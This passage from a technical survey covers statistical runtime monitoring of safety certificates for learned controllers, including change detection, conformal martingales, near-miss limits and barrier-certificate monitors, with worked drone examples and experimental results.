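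The summed detector's apparent advantage in the last row of the table comes with a weak false-alarm guarantee. When ε is 0.001, a run length of 10,000 episodes covers only about ten permitted violations. Raising A to 1,000,000 would increase the detector's delay from 1,900 to about 5,300 episodes.

No choice of statistic removes this obstacle while the monitor relies on independent yes-or-no outcomes. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove a lower bound for the easiest version of the task, telling a system that never fails from one that fails at rate ν. With error probability δ, it takes at least

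ln(1/(2δ)) / (2ν)

independent samples. For ν = 0.003 and δ = 0.01, this is 652. The reason is that a failing system's record looks perfect until the first violation. Their way out is to use the structure of the system instead of sampling it. If a linear model feeds a linear optimisation program and the input error is normally distributed, one optimisation run gives the local violation rate to within a known error. Few deployed controllers are that simple.

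The experiment in *Available Guardrails* detected only 11.3% of shifts of size 2.5% within 2,000 probes, but it combined a small shift with an inefficient monitor. It used five classifiers that sort customer requests by intent, with 30 repetitions each. To simulate a shift in how inputs relate to outcomes, it turned a fraction of confident, correct answers into errors. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, dividing its error budget among the tests.

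Suppose that V in the running example rises by 2.5 percentage points, from 0.05 to 0.075, and the monitor learns every outcome. A summed e-detector with A at 40,000, which keeps the probability of a false alarm within 2,000 episodes below 5%, would need about 900 episodes on average to detect the rise. This rough comparison suggests that the 11.3% figure reflects small shifts and infrequent checks, not a limit on what monitoring can achieve. But if only 5% of episodes had known outcomes, collecting 900 outcomes would take about 18,000 episodes.

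### Gradual drift

All these delays assume that V jumps to a new value and stays there. Wear raises V gradually, so the evidence against the claim is weakest just after the claim becomes false. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2025) studies changes after which the distribution keeps moving in a way the designer cannot predict, such as when debris approaches a satellite or an epidemic starts.

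Their solution extends the idea of a least favourable pair, from the CUSUM section, to a whole sequence of distributions. The designer first lists the distributions that are possible at each time after the change. A sequence of them is least favourable if evidence accumulates most slowly in the detector designed for it when that sequence is the true one. Under any other possible change, high values of the detector's log-likelihood ratio are at least as probable. If this detector is optimal against the least favourable change, it also has the smallest possible worst-case delay over the whole list. Hou and colleagues find that, of the usual approaches to an unknown change, only this one leads to statistics with a simple recursive update.

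For violations, the least favourable change is the lowest V that the designer considers possible at each time, because each violation adds evidence. If a certain fault raises V to at least 0.15 in summer and 0.25 in winter, the detector should use the matching value for each flight's season. With a constant minimum of 0.15, the detector is again the ordinary CUSUM of the running example.

Wear does not fit this scheme neatly, because V passes through every value just above ε as it rises. For the robot arm from the first section, V climbs by 0.0001 per shift and passes 0.05 after 395 shifts. The increments of the CUSUM designed for 0.15 are positive on average only once V exceeds the break-even rate of 0.092, another 419 shifts later. From then on the average increment grows with V, and the sum reaches 9.21 after about 390 more shifts. By this estimate the alarm comes about 810 shifts after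 the certificate became false, when V is 0.13. Chance clusters of violations typically make the alarm 100 to 200 shifts earlier.

Designing for a smaller rise helps when the drift is slow. With q at 0.10, the average gain becomes positive at V = 0.072, and the estimated delay falls from 810 shifts to 720. Slower wear lengthens the delay but makes each shift of delay less dangerous. If V climbed at a quarter of the speed, the estimated delay for q = 0.10 would be about 1,900 shifts, but V would have reached only 0.097 by then, compared with 0.122 at the original speed.

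## Can disturbances or near misses give an earlier warning than violations?

Flights without violations give a violation monitor very little information, but every flight also produces a record of its disturbances and of how close the drone came to breaking its constraint. If gusts are growing stronger, the wind log can show the increase before a violation occurs.

Monitoring disturbances could give a much earlier warning. Suppose that peak gusts follow a normal distribution and their mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations. The divergence between the new and old distributions is then 1.2²/2 = 0.72 per flight, about ten times the 0.0703 from yes-or-no outcomes when V rises from 0.05 to 0.15. At an average run length of 10,000, the first-order delay would be 13 flights instead of 131.

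The distance to the constraint is just as easy to record. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a measure called the robustness value. In one of their examples, a cart balances a pole, and an episode is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The robustness value is the smallest margin at any step. A negative value means a violation, and a small positive one means a near miss.

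### Betting on ranks

The figure of 13 flights assumes that the designer knows both wind distributions. A conformal test martingale requires neither. Its null hypothesis is that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The test has three steps after each flight:

1. Reduce the flight to a single number, its score, such as the peak gust.
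2. Rank the score among all scores so far and turn the rank into a p-value between 0 and 1. If n scores have arrived, including the new one, the p-value is (number of lower scores + θ × number of equal scores) / n. The new score counts as equal to itself, and θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1.
3. Bet that the p-value will not look like a uniform random number.

When the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform, whatever the distribution of gusts. A bet on stronger gusts can multiply wealth by 1 + (p − 0.5), which averages 1 under the null hypothesis. Wealth is then a test supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies as it did for bets on violations.

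The table shows four new flights. The nine flights before them had peak gusts of 3, 4, 5, 5.5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 m/s. To keep the arithmetic simple, θ is always 0.5.

| Peak gust (m/s) | Lower scores | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 6.5 | 5 of 11 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 11 | 10 of 12 | 0.875 | 1.375 | 1.99 |
| 13 | 12 of 13 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 2.91 |

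None of these flights needs to contain a violation. The earlier scores can come from the 953 design scenarios, so the test can also detect a change between design and first use. This works for gusts because the controller does not affect them. A test of distances to the constraint needs fresh validation flights, for the same reason that a baseline for V does.

### A retraining rule tested on wine

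*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of test to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. Its betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, starts with its wealth split equally between betting on high p-values, betting on low ones and not betting. Before each observation, it redistributes 1% of its wealth equally among the three.

They divide the training data into three parts and run one martingale for each, scoring that part with a model trained on the other two. They call for retraining when two of the three martingales reach 100. Each martingale has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 falsely, so the expected number of false crossings is at most 0.03, and the probability of the two needed for a false alarm is at most 1.5%. For long deployments they add Shiryaev–Roberts or CUSUM statistics, which do not lose power in the same way as the record grows.

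Their test case was a model that predicts the quality of white wines from chemical measurements. In one experiment, the martingales first processed 1,000 white wines held out from training, then 1,000 red ones. The table gives the median number of red wines before the alarm over 1,000 repetitions.

| Score | Model | Wealth reaches 100 | CUSUM reaches 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | none | 29 | 29 |
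| True quality minus prediction | neural network | 55 | 55 |
| True quality minus prediction | random forest | 70 | 68 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | random forest | 222 | 221 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | support vector regression | 720 | 721 |

The fastest score uses only the chemical measurements, not the wine's quality. For a drone, the equivalent is testing the wind rather than the flight's outcome. But this score would have raised an alarm even if the model had predicted red wines perfectly. The signed errors took longer to raise an alarm but were more relevant. In a separate run using them, wealth grew fastest for the neural network, whose accuracy fell most after the change.

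Ignoring the sign tripled the random forest's delay, so the choice of score can matter more than the choice between a plain martingale and a CUSUM, at least when the change comes this early.

### Long service and fading contrast

The Simple Jumper slowly loses wealth during safe service, as does any strategy that keeps betting throughout it. In simulations without change, Vovk and colleagues found a median wealth of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million observations. At that rate, wealth falls to about 0.02 after 1,000 flights and to 10⁻¹⁷ after 10,000.

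Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that this loss can cause long detection delays even with a well-chosen bet. In one example, the bet matches the new distribution exactly, but when n is large, detecting a change after n safe observations almost always takes more than 0.09n further observations.

Restarting the bet solves part of the problem. The CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts rules of Vovk and colleagues divide current wealth by wealth at an earlier date, so old losses cancel. But if the gambler mixes several bets, past results still affect how the wealth is split among them. The bet that lost least in safe service holds nearly all the wealth when the change comes, and it may be the wrong one for the new conditions. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that the delay can then grow like the square root of the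 average run length. The Simple Jumper limits the effect by redistributing 1% of its wealth at each step.

Their own detectors start a complete new mixture before every observation and learn the score from the data. To first order, the delay is ln A / D for an average run length of A, where D is the divergence between the new and old distributions. Under a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay is ln T / D, where T is the number of observations before the change. No detector can do better to first order in the setting they study, where T grows large. In a simulation with the 1.2-standard-deviation shift and a fixed score, restarting cut the delay by a factor of up to about 350.

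The test also becomes less sensitive to a lasting change over time, because each new score joins the set against which later scores are ranked. Vovk and colleagues observed this on the wines, where some martingales stopped growing partway through the reds. Suppose that after 1,000 calm flights, every flight is windier than any of those. The first p-values are close to 1, but after 1,000 windy flights the average p-value is only 0.75, although the wind has not eased. If only 50 calm flights had come first, the average would have fallen to 0.75 after 50 windy ones. Such a test therefore needs a long reference record from the design conditions.

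### Alarms without danger and danger without alarms

All these tests reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed, so benign drift sets them off too. Suppose a drone handles wind equally well from every side, the prevailing wind turns from west to north, and the score is the northerly component of the wind. If every new flight scores higher than all 1,000 reference flights, the Simple Jumper multiplies its main stake by almost 1.5 each time. Its wealth starts at 1 and reaches 100 after 15 flights, even though V has stayed at 0.01.

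Lin and colleagues found the same thing in simulation. They trained a small neural network to control the pole-balancing cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the motion would have been very improbable under the training conditions, yet the robustness value stayed high. The controller performed well with heavier and lighter poles but tended to perform worse under higher gravity.

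The opposite failure, in which V rises but the test doesn't detect the change, is more dangerous. Suppose that 15% of a drone's flights carry a heavy load, 20% meet strong wind, and the controller fails only when both occur together. If load and wind are independent, V is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Then the operator moves heavy deliveries to the windier afternoon, where 60% of them meet strong wind, and V triples to 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. Heavy loads still make up 15% of flights and strong wind still occurs in 20%, so a test of loads alone, or of wind alone, is no more likely to raise an alarm than before.

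A score that combines the two would reveal the change. More generally, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that reducing an observation to a score never adds evidence, and loses some unless the score preserves the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions. The designer does not know this ratio in advance, so choosing a score is partly a guess about what might go wrong.

Some engineers monitor a list of assumptions instead of the whole distribution. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues verify a controller under explicit assumptions about its dynamics, sensors and surroundings. They then build a monitor that estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and combine the estimates. For example, if two independent assumptions hold with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, the probability that both hold is their product,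 0.855. On an underwater vehicle and a simulated car that must climb a hill, the combined estimates matched the true frequencies better than the individual estimates did.

Their theory also explains when a failed assumption is a sign of danger. If the system is rarely safe outside the modelled and assumed conditions, a failed assumption means it is unlikely to be safe. But a drone verified for winds up to 10 m/s might still be safe in 70% of flights in stronger wind, in which case a failed wind assumption is weak evidence of danger.

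### Images and other complex disturbances

Camera images and full wind fields have no natural ranking, so the designer must reduce them to something simpler, for example with a classifier trained on past data. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, assume that the designer has samples from normal conditions and from each alternative, such as rain, fog and snow. The classifier labels each new observation, and the gambler bets that the next label will be the most frequent one so far rather than "normal". While conditions are normal, "normal" is the most probable label, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

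The classifier only has to assign the correct label more often than any other single label, so 40% accuracy can suffice when the errors are spread over several labels. The test will eventually raise an alarm under any listed alternative, and its most frequent label will eventually identify which one. This guarantee doesn't cover unlisted alternatives, so an operator who has samples of fog and snow but not of volcanic ash may not detect ash.

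In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) avoid needing such samples by training a neural network to tell recent observations from old ones. If nothing has changed, its guesses can be no better than chance. Each correct guess multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the alarm is raised when wealth reaches 100. Wealth grows in the long run only if more than 62% of the guesses are correct, and the fastest possible alarm takes 13 correct guesses in a row.

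Running two monitors together can help identify why conditions changed. For example, suppose an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. One monitor checks for changes in the images, and the other checks for changes in the aircraft's deviations from the centreline. If the camera degrades, the images change but the deviations should not. At a new airport, both change. The distinction matters because a degraded camera needs replacing, while a new airport calls for new training data.

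The experiment used flight simulator images, with noise added to imitate a degraded camera, and 200 sequences from a different airport. Hindy and colleagues repeated it 100 times and compared their method with a conformal martingale.

| Change | Learned monitor, mean observations to alarm | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| None | no alarm within 200 | no alarm within 200 |

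Both methods always identified the correct change. The learned monitor's average of 14.92 is close to the minimum of 13, so it can have made only about one error per run. The images must have been easy to tell apart, and subtler damage would take longer to detect.

The diagnosis also assumes that a degraded camera does not change the deviations. In real flight, it may change them by misleading the controller, which then steers differently. This experiment drew images from prepared sequences, so noise in one image could not affect the aircraft's later path. On a real runway, alarms from both monitors might mean either a new environment or a camera bad enough to disturb the steering.

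### Near misses with their own limit

Near misses are more closely tied to safety than raw disturbances. The designer tightens the constraint, for example by requiring the drone to stay at least one metre inside its permitted corridor, and monitors how often the drone breaks the tighter constraint. This near-miss rate includes actual violations. An acceptable rate is hard to set because the certificate limits V to 0.05 but provides no limit for the tighter constraint.

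Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, show how to derive such a limit from the design data alone. They treat the number of near misses in the design sample as part of the decision. Any scenario that contains a near miss changes this number, so it counts as one the decision depends on. The ordinary scenario theory then bounds the probability that a new scenario breaks either constraint. This bound loosens as the number of near misses grows.

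One example is a controller for an aircraft's sideways motion, designed on 2,000 scenarios. Only four scenarios were needed to determine the controller, which gives a risk of at most 1.53% of violating the original constraint. The cost exceeded 80% of the guaranteed value in 71 of the design scenarios. Adding the original four gives 75, and the theorem then bounds the risk of exceeding this 80% level at 6.94%, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁷.

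These guarantees are about a finished design, and using them as limits for a near-miss monitor is a direct inference from the theorem. If the distribution has not changed, the near-miss rate exceeds the bound with probability at most β, so the probability of a false alarm is at most the usual α + β. The designer must choose the margin before looking at the design results, or divide β among the margins considered.

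Suppose that in the running example, 30 of the 953 design scenarios come within one metre of the limit, including the 10 that determined the controller. The formula then gives a near-miss limit of about 0.073. The table compares a monitor that tests this near-miss limit with one that tests V ≤ 0.05. It lists first-order delays, measured in flights, at A = 10,000, with each monitor tuned to the new rate.

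| Effect of the drift | Near-miss rate | V | Near-miss monitor | Violation monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margins shrink | 0.20 | 0.04 | 110 | claim still true |
| Margins shrink further | 0.30 | 0.10 | 41 | 446 |
| Severe failures without warning | 0.12 | 0.10 | 660 | 446 |

In the first row, the near-miss monitor gives an early warning, because the certificate's claim is still true. In the last row, it is slower than counting violations. A broken rotor, for example, takes the drone from normal flight to failure without a period of narrow margins. An operator can run both monitors together with doubled thresholds, which adds about 34 flights to the delay of 446.

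An alarm from the near-miss monitor is evidence that the distribution has changed in a way that brings the drone closer to its limit, but it does not show that V exceeds 0.05. The monitor can also fail to detect a rise in the near-miss rate from the 3.1% seen in the design flights if the rate stays below the monitor's 7.3% limit. Fresh validation flights could provide a tighter baseline.

*Post-Design Verification in the Scenario Approach*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Carè, Campi and Garatti, suggests that the theorem's extra property can also concern modified conditions, such as a hacker attack that the designer considered unlikely. By the same reasoning, a designer could define a near miss as a flight that would have failed if the gusts had been 20% stronger. The operator would then replay each logged flight in a simulator with the stronger gusts and count the failures. Comparing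 this count with the one from the design scenarios is fair only if the designer used the same simulator for them.

### Estimating violations that nobody records

Sometimes the log contains neither violations nor distances to the constraint. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing outcomes with predictions. They train a second model to estimate the deployed model's error from its inputs, then use labelled data to choose a threshold above which the estimated error counts as high. During operation, they apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the share of observations whose estimated error exceeds the threshold.

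The second model, which estimates the error, can be quite inaccurate, since it only has to separate high errors from low ones. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed much of the training data for certain groups, such as 80% of the houses above the median on some feature, and then gradually reintroduced those groups in operation. The error estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in error. Even so, they caught between 40% and 90% of the high errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of their flags were false.

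The guarantee against false alarms rests on the assumption that the share of observations flagged despite having low error does not exceed its original level, on average over the time in operation. Suppose an estimator flags 3% of a drone's flights, with violations making up one percentage point and clean flights two. Then the low winter sun makes the camera images look unusual, and the share of all flights that are clean but flagged rises to 7%. The total rises to 8%, just as it would if V had risen from 0.01 to 0.06. Without true outcomes, the operator cannot tell these cases apart.

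Amoukou and colleagues found only small breaches of the assumption in their experiments and do not claim that it always holds. For a certificate, their alarm is best treated as a reason to audit some flights. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the estimator can miss a new type of failure.

### When order carries information

Conformal tests work for any data distribution, but they require the data to be exchangeable. A controller's log often isn't exchangeable even without drift, because successive moments of a flight are dependent. The test can then raise an alarm because of the order of the data, and such an alarm isn't evidence that the environment has changed.

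Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied forecasting models with an add-on that keeps correcting the forecasts from recent errors, while a conformal test martingale monitors those same errors. On five public data streams, including weather, electricity and traffic records, the monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs without injected errors, although the false-alarm limit was 5%.

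They also built a simulation with no changes, since real streams may contain some. Each forecast covered 96 steps and a new one started at every step, so the outcomes for successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values, which made successive errors almost identical. With fresh outcomes for each forecast, a standard martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, within the 5% limit. With shared outcomes and everything else the same, it did so in 58 or 59.

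The drone's equivalent would be to score the last 96 seconds of flight every second. Using only windows that don't overlap restores the guarantee if the disturbances are independent. In the simulation, spacing the forecasts 96 steps apart restored it when the scoring rule was fixed. On the real streams, spacing reduced the share of sequences with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, but without a guarantee. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches, which removes the order within a batch but requires waiting for the batch to fill. For a scenario certificate, one score per independent episode is simpler.

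Models that adjust themselves can also trigger false alarms. In a second simulation by Han and colleagues, the add-on learned how noisy the data were. As its estimate improved, the error scores gradually rose, and the monitor flagged this as drift. Each of the eleven versions that learned the noise level raised alarms in all 60 runs, while each of the eight that held it fixed did so in one to three runs.

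The opposite mistake occurs when there is a real change, because the add-on adapts within one forecast length and its own errors then stop showing the change. A controller that retunes itself could hide drift from its monitor in the same way. It would also fall outside the certificate, which covers only the original, fixed controller.

Testing the errors of a fixed model avoids both effects of learning and can also remove the dependence caused by feedback. Suppose that a drone's tilt follows

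next tilt = 0.9 × current tilt + disturbance.

Successive tilts have a correlation of 0.9, but the operator can isolate the disturbance by subtracting 0.9 times the current tilt from the next one. The resulting residuals are exchangeable whenever the disturbances are, however strongly the tilts depend on one another. If a controller is acting on the system, the model must also account for the controller's commands.

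The model must be accurate, though. If the operator subtracts 0.8 times the current tilt instead, part of the tilt remains in the residuals, and successive residuals have a correlation of about 0.14. If the gambler's bets exploited this small correlation, a long record would raise an alarm. Checking the validation flights for correlation before deployment would reveal the problem.

Han and colleagues found that fixed models' errors showed real change much more clearly. After they injected a lasting shift, an e-detector with A at 400 raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the original model's errors, and in none when it used the add-on's. Without the shift, it raised no alarms over the same period. A detector that used every 96th score and ran to the end of the data detected the shift in 43 of 45 runs, but it also raised alarms in 8 of the 45 runs without a shift. The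 fixed models' errors were still dependent, so the e-detector's run-length guarantee did not apply to them.

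## How well do monitors of learned controllers' certificates work in experiments?

A literature search found no experiment in which a sequential detector monitors a scenario certificate. The closest experiments date from October 2026 and monitor other kinds of guarantee. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) each monitor functions of the system's state whose expected value must not rise. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests the probabilistic models that engineers use to verify a controller. All three papers use betting tests and simulated experiments.

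### Certificates that are functions of the state

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state a nonnegative value. B must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value after the next step must never exceed its current value. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to the value of B at the start. If a flight starts where B is 0.05, the drone leaves the safe region with probability at most 0.05, which is the same guarantee as V ≤ 0.05 for flights from that starting point.

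One of Cao and colleagues' test systems is simple enough to check by hand. A number x starts between −0.4 and 0.4 and must stay between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies it by 1 − x² and by a random factor drawn uniformly between −1 and 2. The square of that factor averages 1, so the expected value of the next x² is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². This makes B = x² a valid barrier certificate. From x = 0.2, the probability of ever leaving the safe range is at most 0.04.

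Supermartingale certificates are a broader class that includes barrier certificates. Some require the certificate's expected value to fall by a set amount per step, which can prove that a system eventually reaches its target.

If a system has no random disturbances, a single step can refute such a certificate, because the monitor can check directly whether the value fell as required. Cao and colleagues cite a monitor for this case that Emily Yu, Đorđe Žikelić and Thomas Henzinger published in 2025. With random disturbances, the value can rise in a single step even if the certificate is valid. In the example above, x² rises in almost a third of steps when x is small. The monitor therefore has to accumulate evidence over many steps, as it does with violations.

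The betting method can also be used with scenario certificates, but the detection delays for barrier certificates don't apply to them, because a barrier certificate provides a number at every step, while a violation log provides only one yes-or-no answer per episode. The steps used to monitor a barrier certificate also don't have to be independent, because the certificate's condition concerns the expected change from the current state, however the system reached it.

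An alarm here is evidence against a condition in the proof. The certificate's safety claim can still be true, because B may tend to rise in some part of the safe region even though the system never becomes unsafe. A scenario certificate includes no function like B, so a designer who wants a signal at every step has to construct one separately.

### From a change in value to a bet

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot on its way to a target 10 units away. Each step takes it 0.01 forwards or, with probability 0.25, 0.01 backwards. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by at least 0.005 per step on average. After each step, the monitor computes

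score = (change in the certificate − allowed change) / b,

where b is large enough to keep the score from falling below −1. With an allowed change of −0.005 and b = 0.02, a backward slip scores 0.75 and a forward step −0.25. The average score is zero as long as slips have probability 0.25, and it becomes positive if they are more frequent.

The gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before each step, and the monitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × score. The earlier bet on violations has the same form if a violation scores 19 and a clean episode scores −1.

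The designer must know enough about the system to choose b and the allowed change well. Suppose a hill raises the probability of a slip to 0.5 at its steepest point, 5 units from the target. The robot then makes no progress on average, and the correct score averages 0.25. But if the designer knows only that the distance cannot be negative and should not grow, the safe choices are an allowed change of 0 and b = 5. Each slip then scores 0.002 and each forward step scores −0.002, so the average score is zero and gives no evidence of a failure. The false-alarm guarantee holds with either choice.

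To set the stake, the monitor looks at past scores and finds the stake that would have made wealth grow fastest on them. The three versions differ in which past scores count most:

- uniform weighting treats all stored scores alike
- temporal weighting favours recent scores
- spatial weighting favours scores from states close to the current one

Because nobody knows in advance how recent or how close a score should be, the temporal and spatial monitors each divide their wealth equally among five betting strategies with different ranges. If only one of the five performs well, it must multiply its wealth by five, or gain 1.6 units of log wealth, to make up for starting with a fifth of the total.

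The monitor also starts a new group of gamblers every 256 observations. The groups share one unit of starting wealth, as in the lifetime guarantee described earlier. In the control experiments, the first group gets half of it, the second a sixth and the eleventh 1/132.

If the alarm threshold is 1/α, the probability of an alarm before the condition has failed anywhere is at most α, however long the system runs. The guarantee does not cover alarms after the first failure, even if the fault has since disappeared.

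### Failures that an average hides

Giacobbe and colleagues tested all three versions on a heated building, a pair of water tanks and a linear controller, with α = 0.05. For these systems they could calculate exactly where the condition failed. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations (in brackets).

| System and fault | Share of observations where the condition failed | Uniform | Temporal | Spatial |
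|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, extra inflow in 35% of steps | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, extra inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% feedback loss | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% feedback loss | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

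The building experiment shows why uniform weighting can miss a failure completely. With 8% heating loss, the condition fails in a quarter of the observations, where the score averages about 0.015. In the rest of the run, the certificate falls faster than required, which brings the overall average down to about −0.029. Because this average is negative, a gambler who weights all scores equally bets nothing. Temporal weighting did no better in this experiment. Spatial weighting compares the current state with similar past states, so the gambler bets only where the condition fails.

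The linear controller has the opposite problem. Its condition fails everywhere, so there is no local pattern to find, but a 5% loss of feedback barely affects the score, which averages 0.0096, compared with 0.038 for a 20% loss. The number of observations needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the average score, so a failure four times weaker takes about 16 times as long to detect. With uniform weighting, the 2,241 observations needed for a 20% loss would become about 36,000 for a 5% loss. A full run has only 32,768, so it is unsurprising that fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm.

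Across all 18 faulty settings of the three systems, spatial weighting raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, uniform weighting in 29.7% and temporal weighting in 28.2%. This ranking depends on the kind of fault. In an artificial process whose condition began to fail only after 2,048 to 8,192 observations, the median delay was 668 observations with temporal weighting, 2,141 with spatial weighting and 3,204 with uniform weighting. Temporal weighting did best here because it discounts old scores, which had become misleading with age.

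The last tests used 16 pairs of neural-network controllers and certificates from earlier work, for tasks including a pendulum and collision avoidance. The faults included slippery ground, false sensor readings and a constant error in the actuators. When the certificate's expected value only had to not rise, spatial weighting raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs and the other two versions in about 11%. When the value had to fall by a small amount per step, all three raised alarms in more than 70% of the same runs, because more runs fail a stricter condition.

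The 43.1% is hard to interpret as a detection rate. A fault may not break the condition in the states a run visits, so some of the runs without an alarm may have contained nothing to detect. Giacobbe and colleagues also slowed the systems' motion to a twentieth of its original speed to get longer runs. At full speed, the monitors would have had fewer observations per run.

### An alarm limit that changes during the episode

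Cao and colleagues test each episode separately. Their gambler bets on the change in B and multiplies wealth by

1 + λ × change in B.

The stake is the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, with each change's weight shrinking by 8% per step. The stake is zero if the sum of changes is negative, and it is capped at 1/B because B can fall by no more than its current value.

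This discounting is necessary because the undiscounted changes add up to the current value of B minus its starting value. If B fell from 0.15 to 0.05 and then climbed steadily to 0.14, the sum would be negative throughout the climb and the gambler would never bet. With discounting, the earlier fall soon has little effect on the sum.

A simpler monitor always stakes the full 1/B. Its wealth is then B divided by B's starting value, so it only tracks B. For α = 0.05, it raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. This works well when B starts near zero. But if x starts at 0.4 in the example above, B starts at 0.16 and would have to reach 3.2. B stays below 1 inside the safe range, so the monitor can't raise an alarm there.

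The other new element is an alarm limit that changes over an episode of K steps. At step t, the monitor raises an alarm if wealth is at least

a^(K−t) / α,

where the designer chooses a. With a = 1, this is the usual constant limit. With a above 1, the limit starts high and falls to 1/α, which suits a drone that wobbles harmlessly after take-off. With a below 1, it starts low and rises to 1/α, which allows earlier alarms.

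The false-alarm bound holds because expected wealth at the alarm is at most 1 while the certificate is valid. An alarm at step s requires wealth of at least a^(K−s)/α, so if we multiply this threshold by the probability of a first alarm at step s and add over all steps, the total is at most 1. If a is at least 1, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α / a^(K−t) by step t and at most α over the whole episode. If a is below 1, the bound for the episode rises to α / a^(K−1).

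The table shows three limits for K = 400 and α = 0.05. The observed rates come from the example with B = x². Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes from each of 1,000 starting points, and the table gives the highest false-alarm rate among those points.

| Limit | Wealth needed at the start | At step 200 | At step 400 | Bound for the episode | Highest rate, full stake | Highest rate, adaptive stake |
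|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (K ln a = −1) | 7.4 | 12 | 20 | 13.6% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| Constant | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Falling (K ln a = 4) | 1,090 | 148 | 20 | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The falling limit can never produce an earlier alarm than the constant one, because it is never lower. It gives more protection early in the episode, with the probability of a false alarm by step 200 capped at 0.7% instead of 5%. The rising limit allows earlier alarms but gives up the 5% guarantee. Cao and colleagues show that if a limit fixed in advance is below 1/α at any step, some valid evidence process exceeds it with probability greater than α.

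They then tested two false certificates. The first was for an oscillator and was valid until an extra disturbance started at step 100. The second was a neural network, paired with a neural-network controller, and was wrong from the start. With the falling limit and the adaptive stake, about 80% of starting points had an alarm rate above the permitted 5% for the first system and 78% for the second. With the full stake, the figures were 18% and 24%.

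These percentages are higher than what an operator would see. It takes many episodes from the same starting point to establish that the alarm rate there exceeds 5%, and the experiment used 1,000. In a single episode, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm about 47% of the time on both systems.

The two systems also show that an alarm can be a poor indicator of danger. The disturbed oscillator never left its safe region in a million simulated episodes, although the monitor raised an alarm in almost half of them. The second system left its safe region in 42.9% of episodes, and stopping it at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%.

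### A robot arm that stops at the alarm

Cao and colleagues also monitored a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, controlled a simulated arm in three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. An episode counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

The experiment introduced six faults. Four rotated the model's movement commands, and one of these also suppressed small movements. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force. Each fault was tested on each task from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 faulty episodes. When an alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

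| Alarm limit | Unsafe episodes out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No stop | 83 |
| Falling | 65 |
| Constant | 40 |
| Rising | 19 |

The rising limit worked best because a late alarm cannot prevent the arm from leaving the workspace. In one episode with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, while the unprotected arm left the workspace at step 206. Most of the remaining failures were fast. Under the strongest push and some rotations, the arm left after 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

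With the rising limit and episodes of 300 steps, the bound on false alarms is 0.1 × e^(299/300), or about 27% per episode, which is weaker than the chosen α of 10%. The monitor did much better than this bound in practice, raising no alarms in episodes without a fault.

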